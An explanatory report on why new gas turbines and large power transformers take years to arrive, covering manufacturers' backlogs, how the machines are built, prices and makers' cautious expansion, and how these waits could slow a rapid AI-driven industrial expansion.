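# Lead times for power generation and grid equipment as limits on rapid industrial expansion

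## What is a lead time, and how could one limit an industrial expansion?

A lead time is the time between ordering a piece of equipment and receiving it. Most goods arrive within days or weeks, but the machines that produce and carry electricity take years. An article in the trade publication Utility Dive puts the lead time for large gas turbines at more than five years. *Transformers in 2026*, a market overview in the power-industry magazine POWER, gives an average of 144 weeks for the transformers that connect new power plants to the grid. Builders of AI data centers, who want a lot of electricity soon, now compete with utilities and manufacturers for the same equipment, and lead times have lengthened.

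These waits matter outside the electricity business because a country that wants much more industry needs more generation and grid capacity, unless it has plenty to spare. This familiar planning problem has lately become part of an argument about advanced AI. Several writers describe a future in which AI systems direct, and robots carry out, a faster industrial expansion than any on record. The robots and the factories that build them would need electricity. If a new power plant still took five years to obtain, the expansion might have to wait for it.

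### From generator to factory

Electricity passes through a chain of equipment before a factory can use it. In a gas plant, a turbine spins a generator, which produces power at a fairly low 2,300 to 24,000 volts, according to PJM's *How Transmission Works* (2024), a fact sheet from a US grid operator. A generator step-up transformer next to the plant then raises the voltage to 100,000 volts or more. At a higher voltage, the same power needs less current, and current heats the wires, so a line carrying that power at ten times the voltage loses about a hundredth as much energy. Transmission lines carry the power to a substation near the users, where other transformers lower the voltage to between 4,160 and 34,500 volts. Local lines then deliver the power to the users.

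Most factories sit at the end of one of those local lines. A factory can instead connect directly to the high-voltage network, but according to the CPUC, California's utility regulator, this makes economic sense only for customers who use large amounts of energy. Such a customer still needs its own transformers, because its machines cannot run at transmission voltage. Switchgear and circuit breakers all along the route cut off a section when something fails.

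The factory gets power only when all of these items work, so the last one to be ready sets the date. Suppose a developer orders a step-up transformer and high-voltage switchgear on the same day. At the average lead times that POWER reports for the second quarter of 2025, the switchgear arrives after 44 weeks and the transformer after 144. The switchgear then sits in storage for almost two years, so getting it sooner would not have sped up the project. POWER also warns, drawing on a report by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie and the trade group American Clean Power, that a team with transformers secured on a 12-month schedule may find breakers, switchgear or wire just as scarce. Speeding up the whole project therefore requires shortening several waits at once, including the wait for the grid operator to approve the connection. On-site generation, meaning power made where the factory uses it,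 avoids the long transmission line but still requires a generator.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a factory uses it. One large power plant produces about a gigawatt at full output. Axios' *Gas demand creates turbine backlog and GOP dilemma* (2025) reported that the manufacturer GE planned to deliver 80 heavy-duty gas turbines a year, totaling 20 GW. That averages a quarter of a gigawatt per turbine, so four turbines match one large plant.

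A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, which is power multiplied by time. A one-gigawatt plant produces 1 TWh in 1,000 hours and 8.76 TWh if it runs for all 8,760 hours of a year.

Power plants do not run at full output all year. *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, a reference page from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), puts American capacity at about 1,281 GW at the end of 2025. Running constantly at that capacity, those plants would generate about 11,200 TWh a year. In 2025 they generated 4,429 TWh, about 40% of that. Solar panels stop at night, some gas plants run only during the few hours of highest demand, and every plant sometimes shuts down for repairs. Industrial customers bought 1,042 TWh of the total, an average draw of about 119 GW. A factory whose robots work day and night needs a steady supply, so a gigawatt of nuclear capacity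 would serve it better than a gigawatt of solar panels.

### What fills a lead time

The lead time for a turbine or a transformer runs from the order to delivery by the factory. It includes the wait for a slot, which is a place in the factory's schedule, and the time to make the item. Crews then need more months to move the equipment to the site, install it and test it before first power. Because slots are scarce, buyers now pay to hold one before they place a firm order, a practice known as slot reservation. Siemens Energy told Axios in March 2025 that its turbine slots for 2027 to 2029 were selling faster than it could add capacity.

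A simple rule connects the wait to the size of the queue:

lead time in years = backlog ÷ yearly output

Backlog here means everything customers have ordered that the factory has not yet delivered. Suppose a factory delivers 20 transformers a year and has 60 on order. A new customer joins the queue behind those 60 and receives a transformer in three years. If each transformer takes a year to make, 20 of the 60 are in production and 40 have not been started, so the new customer waits two years for production to begin and another year for the transformer to be made.

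If a boom raises orders to 30 transformers a year while the factory still delivers 20, after two years the backlog has grown to 80 and the lead time to four years, even though production has not slowed. In a slump, the backlog shrinks until only the 20 units in the workshop remain, and the lead time falls to one year. It cannot fall further unless the factory finds a quicker way to make a transformer. A long lead time may therefore reflect only high demand.

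The history of large transformers suggests that most of the current wait is time spent in a queue before production starts. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* cites a 2014 US Department of Energy study that put average lead times in 2010 at 5 to 12 months for American producers and 6 to 16 months for foreign ones, stretching toward 18 to 24 months when demand was high. By 2024, Wood Mackenzie's average for transformers had reached 120 weeks. A producer that delivered in five months, queue included, cannot have needed more than five months to build the unit. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of figures may not cover the same mix of transformers, and shortages of steel or skilled staff can slow production itself. But demand has certainly jumped, with orders for generator step-up transformers up 274% since 2019, according to POWER. Gas turbine orders also exceed manufacturing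 capacity. The law firm Foley & Lardner counts 110 GW of orders worldwide against 60 to 70 GW of capacity.

The rule simplifies the market by assuming that a factory serves customers in order, but some customers pay for an earlier place in the queue. A nervous buyer may also order from two manufacturers and cancel one order, so the backlog overstates real demand. Long queues can grow longer still because they encourage early orders. In May 2025, a manufacturer warned S&P Global that buyers who order later will wait longer, which gives buyers a good reason to order before they need to.

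Each factory has its own queue. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker interviewed by POWER, denies that there is any shortage and claims he can deliver a substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He says utilities wait years because their rules keep them with a few familiar suppliers. Tarver has a commercial interest in selling transformers, and POWER found his claim difficult to validate, but some factories could have short queues while others have long ones.

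### A delay and a limit on growth

The effect of a long lead time on an expansion depends on whether it causes a single delay or slows every step. Without constraints, an economy that doubles every year would be about 1,000 times its starting size after ten years. If it first had to wait three years for power and then grew at the same rate, it would reach that size in year 13. From then on it would be an eighth of the size it would otherwise have been at any given date, which is a large gap, but the growth would only have been postponed. If a power shortage instead stretched every doubling from one year to three, the economy would be only ten times its starting size after ten years, and it would take thirty years to reach 1,000 times.

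The wait for a production slot tends to be a temporary delay, because manufacturers can add factories, which can clear the queue and shorten the wait for later customers. But if orders keep doubling faster than factory output does, the queue never clears. The time needed to make and install the equipment, by contrast, recurs with each new generation of plants.

A small piece of mathematics shows how much this second kind of waiting costs. Let an economy put all its output into new equipment, let *a* be the growth rate it would reach if equipment appeared at once, and let every item take *L* years to arrive, a gap known as the construction lag. The equipment that arrives today left the drawing board *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller, so the actual growth rate *g* has to satisfy

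g = a · e^(−gL)

If an economy would double every year without a construction lag, a one-year lag lengthens its doubling time to a little under 1.6 years, and a three-year lag lengthens it to about 2.4 years. The doubling time rises by less than the lag because the economy keeps ordering equipment while it waits, and each year's orders are larger than the last. These figures assume the same lag for all equipment. A power plant may take years while a robot takes weeks, and the slow item limits growth only to the extent that the rest of the economy cannot grow without it.

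### The expectation of yearly doubling

Some writers expect an economy run by AI to double its robots or its output in about a year, while today's world economy takes about twenty years to double. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates a doubling time of about a year for physical output. He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others and assumes that machines do all the work.

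The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. In it, a superintelligent AI directs new factories in special economic zones during 2028, and by the end of that year the zones make a million new robots a month. The zones' doubling time would be about a year if they relied on their own production, and is shorter while they can buy from everyone else. The scenario has AI computing draw 38 GW worldwide in 2026, but it gives no power figure for the robot economy, where factories build solar panels and other equipment in bulk before they are needed.

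In the *AI 2027* scenario, industry expands quickly by converting existing factories, as car factories were converted to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. The notes to *AI 2027* give a very uncertain guess that a million superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times faster. A converted factory already has its building, workforce and grid connection, so the robot economy can begin without waiting for new ones. In the first years, it would buy or strip much of what it needs from the existing economy.

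The opposing view is that physical equipment cannot be hurried. Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, describes the sceptics' version in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, in which factory build times and regulation keep AI from changing the economy quickly and the whole process takes decades. Equipment makers give reasons consistent with this. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) explains that extra shifts raise the output of gas turbines only marginally. New factories need permits, a town with enough trained workers, and machinery that other industries are also queuing for, and the investment pays only if the boom lasts for many years. The limits on machinery and workers are harder to dismiss than permits, which are a matter of law, or investors' caution.

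Robot production faces a similar limit. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that output now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, would limit production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, though Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* comes to 12 million a year, but that figure includes robots of every shape.

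Much of this evidence describes a slow start, a delay in the sense above, and people who expect fast growth mostly accept that it will happen. Binder writes that the time firms take to adopt the technology may delay an industrial explosion without stopping it. In his model of the early years, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. It is harder to say whether power equipment also slows the doublings after that. Converting existing factories helps less here than it does with robots, because a car plant already has much of what robot production needs, while heavy-duty turbines and large transformers come from specialised factories whose order books are already full.

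## Why does a new gas turbine take years to arrive?

Three companies dominate the market for heavy-duty gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Building a turbine takes at most about a year and a half, but in mid-2026 buyers faced waits of around five years, most of which would pass before work on their turbine began.

### The order books

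At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova had 53 GW of firm orders for gas turbines and 63 GW of slot reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Buyers could still cancel the reservations, which make up more than half of the 116 GW total.

The gas turbine capacity that GE Vernova has under contract more than doubled in a year. It was 55 GW in the middle of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 83 GW by the end of that year. Between April and June 2026 it rose from 100 to 116 GW even though the company shipped 3 GW, so customers must have signed for about 19 GW of new capacity in three months. The company aims to produce 20 GW a year. In October it raised its forecast for the end of 2026 to at least 130 GW, from 125 GW in July (Teleborsa, *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026*, 2026).

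Siemens Energy sold 194 gas turbines in its 2025 financial year (Siemens Energy, 2025) and had firm orders for about 60 GW at the end of March 2026. S&P Global reported that the company expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, and that it tries to turn reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average. Its November results showed that orders in the gas business rose 45.9% over the year to €32.8 billion, according to a Turkish investor page, *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026).

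Mitsubishi has the shortest queue of the three. Its backlog has reached 35 GW, counting only large turbines, which it will deliver between 2028 and 2030 (Penrod, 2026). Mitsubishi sold 16 GW of them in the 2025 financial year. In November its parent company, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026), raised its forecast for the year's orders by ¥346 billion to ¥8 trillion, a total that also covers defence and other businesses.

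| Maker | Under contract | Delivery years on sale |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, June 2026 | 116 GW (53 firm, 63 reserved) | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy, March 2026 | About 60 GW firm | 2029 and 2030, filling quickly |
| Mitsubishi, August 2026 | 35 GW, large turbines only | 2029 and 2030, few slots left |

Foley & Lardner puts orders at 110 GW a year and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW, so the world's backlog would grow by 40 to 50 GW a year, or seven to ten months of factory output, as long as orders continue at that rate. Takao Tsukui, who runs Mitsubishi Heavy's American business, expects orders to exceed 100 GW again in 2026 and demand to stay strong into 2027, according to 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with Nikkei Asia. By Mitsubishi's count, 2025 was the strongest year since 2000.

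### Working through GE Vernova's queue

At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would need 5.8 years to deliver 116 GW, which takes it to the spring of 2032. But the company plans to raise its output to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises evenly between those dates, and nobody cancels, the queue shrinks like this:

| Period | Output | Left of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2026 | 10 GW | 106 GW |
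| 2027 | 22 GW | 84 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 60 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 33 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 3 GW |

The last 3 GW would leave the factory in the first weeks of 2031. This matches a July report that GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

If every reservation lapsed, the factories would have only the 53 GW of firm orders to fill. By the same arithmetic, they would finish around November 2028, a little over two years after the count, instead of early 2031. A new customer could then have a turbine in about half the time. This is unlikely, because buyers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders in a single quarter, but it shows how much of the wait comes from reservations that buyers can still drop.

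New orders push the date back. Suppose the company does end 2026 with 130 GW under contract, follows its plan and then holds output at 30 GW a year. Six months of new orders would have moved the end of the queue back by about ten months, to about November 2031. A buyer who joined the queue at the end of 2026 would wait almost five years, slightly longer than one who joined in June, even though the factories would be producing more.

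All of these dates depend on a planned rise in output that the company has not yet sustained. It shipped 3 GW between April and June, a rate of 12 GW a year. At that rate, 116 GW would take nearly ten years to ship. The factories may be able to produce more than this, because shipments vary from quarter to quarter and new machine tools were still arriving.

### Why published waits disagree

News reports put the wait for a turbine at three to six years, and the next free delivery date between 2028 and 2031. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the count includes only firm orders. Siemens Energy described itself as "booked out" until its 2028 financial year while GE Vernova was selling delivery slots for 2031. Siemens was probably describing firm orders, because it also said that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling up. GE Vernova's firm orders alone also run to 2028.

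The date of a report matters as much. According to Power Magazine's *We’re Writing a New Chapter*, an undated interview with the head of Mitsubishi's turbine business, Mitsubishi Power, delivery times have risen from 18 months to as much as 40. They had reached five years by July 2026, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). In March 2025, Siemens Energy was selling slots for 2027 to 2029, and about a year later it was selling slots for 2029 and 2030. A figure that was accurate in early 2025 can be two years too short for a buyer in late 2026.

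Waits also differ by maker and by model. A factory cannot give a slot for one model to a buyer who needs another, because the two may not share tooling or parts, and a power plant designed around one maker's turbine needs an expensive redesign to use another maker's. Smaller machines do not always come sooner. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which makes small and medium-sized turbines, told Nikkei Asia that its orders stretch about five years ahead. GE Vernova's total also includes smaller machines, called aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines.

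The industry average is lower than GE Vernova's figure. The three manufacturers' order books total between 210 and 250 GW, depending on whether Siemens Energy's reservations count. The world can build 60 to 70 GW of turbines a year, so that is three to four years of work. The true average is probably longer, because part of that capacity belongs to other manufacturers. A utility that counts until the plant produces power will also report a longer wait than a manufacturer that counts until the turbine leaves the factory.

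### How makers build a turbine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas past rows of blades, which turn a shaft. Part of the power drives the compressor and the rest drives a generator. The hotter the gas when it reaches the first row of blades, the more electricity the plant gets from the same fuel. In the newest models the gas arrives at around 1,600°C, hotter than the melting point of the nickel alloys in the blades. The blades don't melt because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow passages inside them and out through small holes, and a ceramic coating shields their surface.

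These blades, and the stationary vanes that steer the gas between the rotating rows, are the hardest parts to make. A foundry first moulds a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages and injects wax around it to form a copy of the blade. Workers dip the wax into ceramic slurry many times, letting each layer dry, then melt the wax out to leave a hollow shell. They pour in molten alloy under vacuum and draw the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal's crystals grow along the length of the blade or form a single crystal, which keeps the blade from stretching in the heat. Workers then dissolve the core, heat-treat the blade, inspect it with X-rays, grind it, drill the cooling holes and coat it. A flaw at any stage can turn a nearly finished blade into scrap, and flaws are more likely in larger blades.

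Few foundries can cast blades as large as a power turbine needs. Two American companies, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, cast many of them and also supply jet engine makers. A turbine maker that wants more blades therefore competes with the aircraft industry for furnaces and skilled workers. Switching to a new foundry takes time, because the turbine maker has to check that the foundry's castings will last for years at high temperature.

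The shaft that carries the blades is a stack of heavy metal discs. Each disc starts as an ingot, which a very large press squeezes into shape to close up voids and strengthen the metal. Manufacturers then heat-treat the disc, check it for hidden cracks with ultrasound, and machine it for weeks. Only a few forges, including Japan Steel Works and Doosan in South Korea, have presses for the largest pieces. The same forges make generator shafts and parts for nuclear reactors, so a boom in any kind of power plant adds to their queue.

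In the last stage, assembly, workers clamp the discs together, fit the blades, balance the rotor so that it does not shake itself apart at full speed, and lower it into the bottom half of a casing before bolting on the top. This requires heavy cranes, a long factory floor and experienced fitters. GE Vernova is expanding mainly by adding equipment inside its factories. It had installed about 325 new machines by mid-2026 and expected about 400 by the end of the year.

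Testing mainly delays new designs. Mitsubishi Power runs a full-size power plant, T-Point 2, where it tests the durability of turbines for at least 8,000 hours, or eleven months of continuous running. Customers who buy an established model do not wait for this testing, but a new blade design or a faster casting method may need most of a year of running before a cautious utility will trust it.

No maker publishes how long it takes to build a turbine, but the 18 months from order to delivery before the boom is a rough upper limit. Production cannot have taken longer unless the maker had begun some parts early. The foundry and the forge can work at the same time, so production time depends on the slowest chain of parts plus assembly, rather than the sum of every step. If 18 months is right, at least three and a half years of a five-year wait is time spent in the queue. The limit is rough because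 a factory with a free assembly bay in 2026 might still have had to wait for blades.

### What the shortage has done to prices

Tsukui says contract prices for gas turbines rose about 20% in the year to September 2026. He attributes the rise to labour, raw materials, supply chains and interest rates. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Mitsubishi's cost of making a turbine had nearly doubled in a few years.

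Higher costs explain only part of the rise, however, because the makers' profits have grown faster than their sales. GE Vernova's profit margin before interest, tax and depreciation rose from 8.1% to 15.4% in a year, for reasons that Teleborsa says include higher prices, larger volumes and better productivity. The company's finance chief also credited careful selection of orders, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026). At Siemens Energy, operating profit in the gas business rose by €1.1 billion, which dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy* (2026) links to high prices for turbines and grid equipment. Both companies also sell other products, and their margins would have improved somewhat even without the shortage.

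Higher prices have probably only begun to raise GE Vernova's profits, because the turbines it delivers in 2026 mostly carry prices from contracts signed earlier, when the queue was shorter. An investor column, finanzen.at's *GE Vernova* (2026), reports that the higher prices for heavy-duty turbines are just starting to reach the company's results. Buyers who sign now will pay most of the higher price when their machines arrive, around 2030. A buyer can get ahead of others by paying more, but the supply of turbines won't grow until somebody enlarges a factory or a foundry.

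### Why makers expand cautiously

Turbine makers plan only modest increases in capacity compared with their orders, although high prices and full order books would normally draw in a lot more. GE Vernova's planned rise from 20 to 30 GW a year by 2030 is about 11% growth a year, a rate that would double output in six to seven years. Its chief executive, Strazik, has said that much of the added capacity will fit inside existing factories. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity for large turbines between its 2024 and 2030 financial years by spending more than ¥100 billion (about $635 million) on plants in Japan and the United States. If every maker increased its capacity by half, as GE Vernova plans to, the world could produce 90 to 105 GW a year. That is still a little below the current rate of orders, so the queue would keep growing, though very slowly.

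Turbine makers can afford to expand further. GE Vernova held $13.1 billion in cash in mid-2026, and in October it agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage grid equipment. Advance payments and new slot reservations helped nearly double Siemens Energy's free cash flow to €8.8 billion. The company then announced plans to buy back up to €9 billion of its own shares by 2030, according to Reuters' *Siemens Energy erfreut Anleger mit Dividenden-Sprung* (2026). At its maximum, the buyback would be more than ten times what Mitsubishi will spend to double its turbine capacity, although Mitsubishi's figure covers only its own plants, not any expansion by the foundries and forges that supply it.

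Turbine makers are holding back from expanding mostly because they fear being left with empty factories. Demand has collapsed before, notably after the American gas-plant boom around 2000, and the industry spent much of the past decade with more capacity than it could use. Many people also expected the move away from fossil fuels to end the business. The Japan Times reported in 2025 that Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, wanted to stay "as lean as possible" and planned to increase output by making the production chain more efficient. A new factory might open in 2029 and would need orders through the 2030s to pay for itself, but as of mid-2026 even GE Vernova's queue ended in early 2031. Siemens Energy is also cautious about hiring. It added about 5,000 people in a year, but its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said it was too early to tell whether hiring would continue to 2030, and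 he wants to avoid having to restructure later.

Whether this caution is sensible depends on how long the demand lasts, and the makers are optimistic that it will. Strazik describes an "electricity investment super cycle" in its early stages, and says customers are already discussing deliveries in 2032 and beyond. Each turbine sold also brings decades of maintenance work, which gives a maker a reason to sell more turbines even at a lower price. Ito argues that data centers are not the only source of growth in electricity demand. Penrod (2026), in *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*, reported that utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of Mitsubishi's new turbine orders in 2024 and 2025. Penrod also reported that Ito expects only a limited effect if some of the projected demand never appears.

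That figure offers less protection than it seems to, because it is based on who signed the contract, not who will use the electricity. A utility may order a turbine because data centers have asked it for power. If the cost of generating off the grid sends data centers back to the utilities, as Ito forecasts, utility orders would depend on them even more. Tsukui attributes much of the boom to American data centers, but according to the Nikkei Asia report of his interview, some states are resisting new ones and developers often revise or delay their plans. If enough of those plans failed, utilities could drop reservations first and the queue could shorten quickly.

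The makers therefore base their planned growth in output on what they expect to sell, and they might expand their factories faster if buyers guaranteed orders for twenty years. The foundries and forges would also have to expand, and those companies face the same risk with less of the profit. No maker has yet had to test how quickly the whole supply chain could grow if demand were certain.

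## Why does a large transformer take years to arrive?

Even after its turbine arrives, a power plant cannot send electricity over long distances without a generator step-up transformer. In mid-2025 American buyers waited an average of 144 weeks for one. As with turbines, most of the wait passes before work on the order begins, but far more companies make transformers. More than 260 build power transformers in about 400 factories, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, an account of a 2026 report by the consultancy Rystad Energy. Some of the factories in Asia deliver much sooner than those in Europe and North America.

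### Why makers design large transformers one at a time

A transformer consists mainly of a steel core and two coils of insulated wire, called windings. Alternating current in one winding magnetises the core first one way and then the other, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second winding. A winding with ten times as many turns as the other has ten times the voltage and a tenth of the current.

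If a 400-megawatt plant generates at 20,000 volts and feeds a 345,000-volt line, its step-up transformer carries about 11,500 amperes in each phase on the generator side and about 670 on the grid side. The generator-side winding therefore needs very thick copper, and the grid-side winding needs thick insulation.

A design for one site seldom suits another. The voltages depend on the generator and the local grid. Buyers also specify how far the transformer must limit the current in a short circuit, how much energy it may lose as heat, and sometimes a maximum height so that it fits under a railway bridge. Each requirement can change the number of turns in the windings, the insulation or the shape of the tank. Fayyaz (2026), an analyst at the research firm PTR, writes in *24+ Month Lead Times* that makers cannot mass-produce these units because each one must meet its project's requirements and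 pass its own tests.

Some of the variety in transformer designs comes only from habit. The US power system has more than 80,000 types of transformer, according to a federal advisory council's count cited by Utility Dive. *Transformer troubles*, an article by Wood Mackenzie analysts Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske, reports that utilities often ask for custom versions of even small parts, which holds back output. Kaufmann Electric, a German substation builder, used to design a transformer for every project but now uses one design for about 80% of them, according to pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). Standard designs would be harder to adopt for the largest units because few buyers order them and they have to fit existing equipment.

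### From steel sheet to substation

The core starts as grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel that the mill rolls and heats until its crystals line up in one direction. The steel magnetises easily in that direction, so less energy turns to heat each time the current reverses. The sheets are about a quarter of a millimetre thick and have an insulating coating, because a solid block of steel would carry currents that waste energy. Machines cut the sheets into strips, and workers stack thousands of them so that the joints overlap with almost no gaps.

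Winding is the manufacturing step that depends most on skill. Workers guide paper-wrapped copper by hand onto a large, slowly turning drum called a former, pack each turn against the last and insert spacers that leave channels for oil. Machines wind small transformers quickly, but one coil for a large unit can take a skilled crew weeks. A torn wrapping or a misplaced turn can cause a failure years later.

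The paper and pressed board that insulate the coils soak up water from the air, and damp insulation breaks down at high voltage, so workers heat the core and coils in a vacuum oven for days. The coils shrink as they dry, and workers tighten them again before lowering the core and coils into a steel tank. They pump out the air and fill the tank with oil, which insulates the coils and carries heat to the radiators.

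Next, engineers test the transformer at voltages well above normal, including sharp pulses that imitate lightning, and look for small discharges inside the insulation. If it fails, workers have to drain it, open it, find the fault and dry it again.

A finished transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes. Before shipping, crews usually drain the oil, fill the tank with dry gas and remove the radiators. The transformer then travels by ship, on a special railcar with many axles, or in a slow road convoy that needs permits and a check of every bridge. At the site, another crew reassembles it, refills it with oil under vacuum and repeats some of the tests.

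Outside suppliers can also delay the work. The bushings, which carry the current through the tank wall, and the tap changers, which adjust the voltage while the transformer is running, come from a few qualified suppliers. According to Fayyaz, these components most often hold up a build, however far along the rest of the transformer is.

Before the pandemic, a buyer could get a large power transformer in 12 to 14 months, including any queue, according to Fayyaz. Design and production together should therefore take roughly that long at most. If they take a year, about 92 weeks of the 144-week lead time pass before anyone starts on the order.

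### How long buyers wait

Most reports quote Wood Mackenzie's figures. The quarterly readings below come from its *Making the connection* (2025), a set of slides produced with the trade group American Clean Power. The 2021 figure comes from Chopra and Boucher's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, and the 2024 figure from Schwartz's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, both also published by Wood Mackenzie.

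| Period | Power transformers | Generator step-up transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 50 weeks | About 50 weeks |
| 2024 | About 150 weeks | About 150 weeks |
| January to March 2025 | 138 weeks | 148 weeks |
| April to June 2025 | 128 weeks | 143.4 weeks, often quoted as 144 |

The wait roughly tripled in three years and then eased a little. Chopra and Boucher give a lower average for 2024, 120 weeks, perhaps because they include more kinds of transformer. They also report a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units, so a buyer's wait can differ from the average by more than a year.

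The slides attribute the 2025 figures to a "Lead Time Benchmarking Product" that groups transformers by type but not by voltage. The average for power transformers therefore combines modest substation units with some of the largest units on the grid. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, a newsletter article from Global Data Center Hub (2026), describes the source as a survey of orders by utilities and developers. The slides do not give the number of orders or specify whether the waits are manufacturers' quotes or actual delivery times. The difference matters because transformers delivered in 2025 were ordered two or three years earlier, so their delivery times reflect an older queue than current quotes do.

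The "up to four years" often cited in news reports is the slow end of the range. It comes from the International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid*, based on a 2024 industry survey that also found average lead times for large power transformers had almost doubled since 2021. The US advisory council NIAC gave a range of two to four years in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) and reported that one American factory was quoting five. According to pv magazine, the accounting firm PwC also gives four years as the upper limit, and only for high-capacity units. These four-year figures match the top of Wood Mackenzie's range, 210 weeks.

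Evidence for 2026 is thinner. *It Can Take Three Years to Replace a Giant Grid Transformer*, in the newsletter Energy News Beat, gives a wait of more than 160 weeks for step-up transformers early in the year but names no source. Rystad's report gives two to three years for power transformers in Europe and North America, and three to six years in some cases, but says the waits have mostly stopped growing. Fayyaz gives four to five years for large units in Europe. The agricultural lender CoBank reported in July 2026 that some grid equipment took three or four years, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. A typical American buyer in 2026 probably still waits between two and a half and three years, and there is no good evidence that the wait has fallen since 2025.

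### What lengthened the queue

American demand for generator step-up transformers grew by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for power transformers grew by 116%. Wood Mackenzie attributes the growth in step-up units mainly to renewable energy. A gigawatt of solar power spread over five sites needs at least five step-up transformers, and yearly solar installations grew by more than 400% over the same period. Utilities were also replacing transformers from the 1970s and 1980s, and new factories and data centers needed substations.

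Wood Mackenzie estimated that demand for step-up transformers in 2025 was twice the available supply. The shortage is real, but that gap overstates how fast the queue is growing. If buyers had placed orders at twice the rate of deliveries, waits would have grown by a year every year, but they fell slightly in early 2025. One likely reason is that Wood Mackenzie's supply figure accounts for the existing backlog, so it excludes production slots that earlier buyers already hold. Long waits also lead developers to delay or cancel projects.

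Factories were poorly prepared for such a jump. Eva Gonzalez Isla, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, told pv magazine that demand for grid equipment had been fairly flat for a decade and that some factories had closed. She says manufacturers hesitate to invest because they fear another brief wave of orders. Chopra and Boucher point out that a new transformer plant can take decades to break even, and that existing makers already have full order books and higher margins. Schwartz found that margins on power transformers had roughly quadrupled since 2020, to about 20% of the unit's cost. Steel and copper prices had stabilised by then, but transformer prices stayed high.

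Core steel is the scarcest material. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer of the grain-oriented kind, and imported electrical steel carries a 50% tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026). Steelmakers can switch some production between types of electrical steel, and some mills had shifted capacity towards motors for electric cars. U.S. Steel opened a new line for 200,000 tons a year in Arkansas and planned to use most of it for the non-oriented steel in motors and vehicles. To avoid the duty on raw steel, transformer makers buy finished cores from Mexico and Canada, and monthly imports of cores rose from about $10 million in 2018 to more than $40 million in 2025, according to Cuthrell's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (2025).

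Thomas and colleagues report that manufacturers name a shortage of specialist workers as a main reason for not raising output. A new factory can buy winding machines, but it needs several years to build up a crew that can wind a coil for a 345,000-volt line without mistakes. Custom designs also require engineers, and Gonzalez Isla says the time it takes to train them slows expansion. The copper wire for large windings is another bottleneck, because few suppliers make it to the required specifications.

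The United States imports about 80% of its power transformers. American buyers would wait much longer without these imports, but relying on them exposes buyers to tariffs and to competition from other countries. Europe supplies about 40% of the large power transformers that America imports, according to Fayyaz, but Europe is using more of its output itself. Rystad expects Europe to become a net importer.

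All this has raised prices. Since 2019, American prices have risen by 77% for power transformers and 45% for step-up transformers, Thomas and colleagues report. A 211-megavolt-ampere step-up transformer cost $1.9 million in 2019 and almost $3 million in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie. The power plant it serves can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer would gladly pay double to get the transformer a year earlier. Some developers now pay a premium for production slots before they have chosen a site. As with turbines, higher payments increase supply only if manufacturers spend them on factories.

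### Smaller transformers and switchgear

Distribution transformers, the units on poles and in street cabinets that supply homes and small businesses, show that a shortage of this kind can end fairly quickly. Their lead times peaked above 100 weeks in 2023 and had fallen to 30 weeks on average by the second quarter of 2025, according to Cuthrell. Factories make them in large numbers, with about 1.5 million shipped in 2021, and more than 30 companies compete in the American market. Schwartz explains that utilities also stockpiled pole-top units in 2022 and 2023, and when they stopped, demand fell and the queue shortened.

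Factories and data centers need three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which are larger than pole-top units and stand on concrete bases. The average wait for them rose from 30 to 46 weeks in a single quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie expects the American shortfall to grow from about 27,500 units in 2025 to about 43,700 in 2030, while pole-top units go into surplus. An industrial boom would therefore lengthen the wait for pad-mounted units first, but they would still arrive much sooner than large power transformers.

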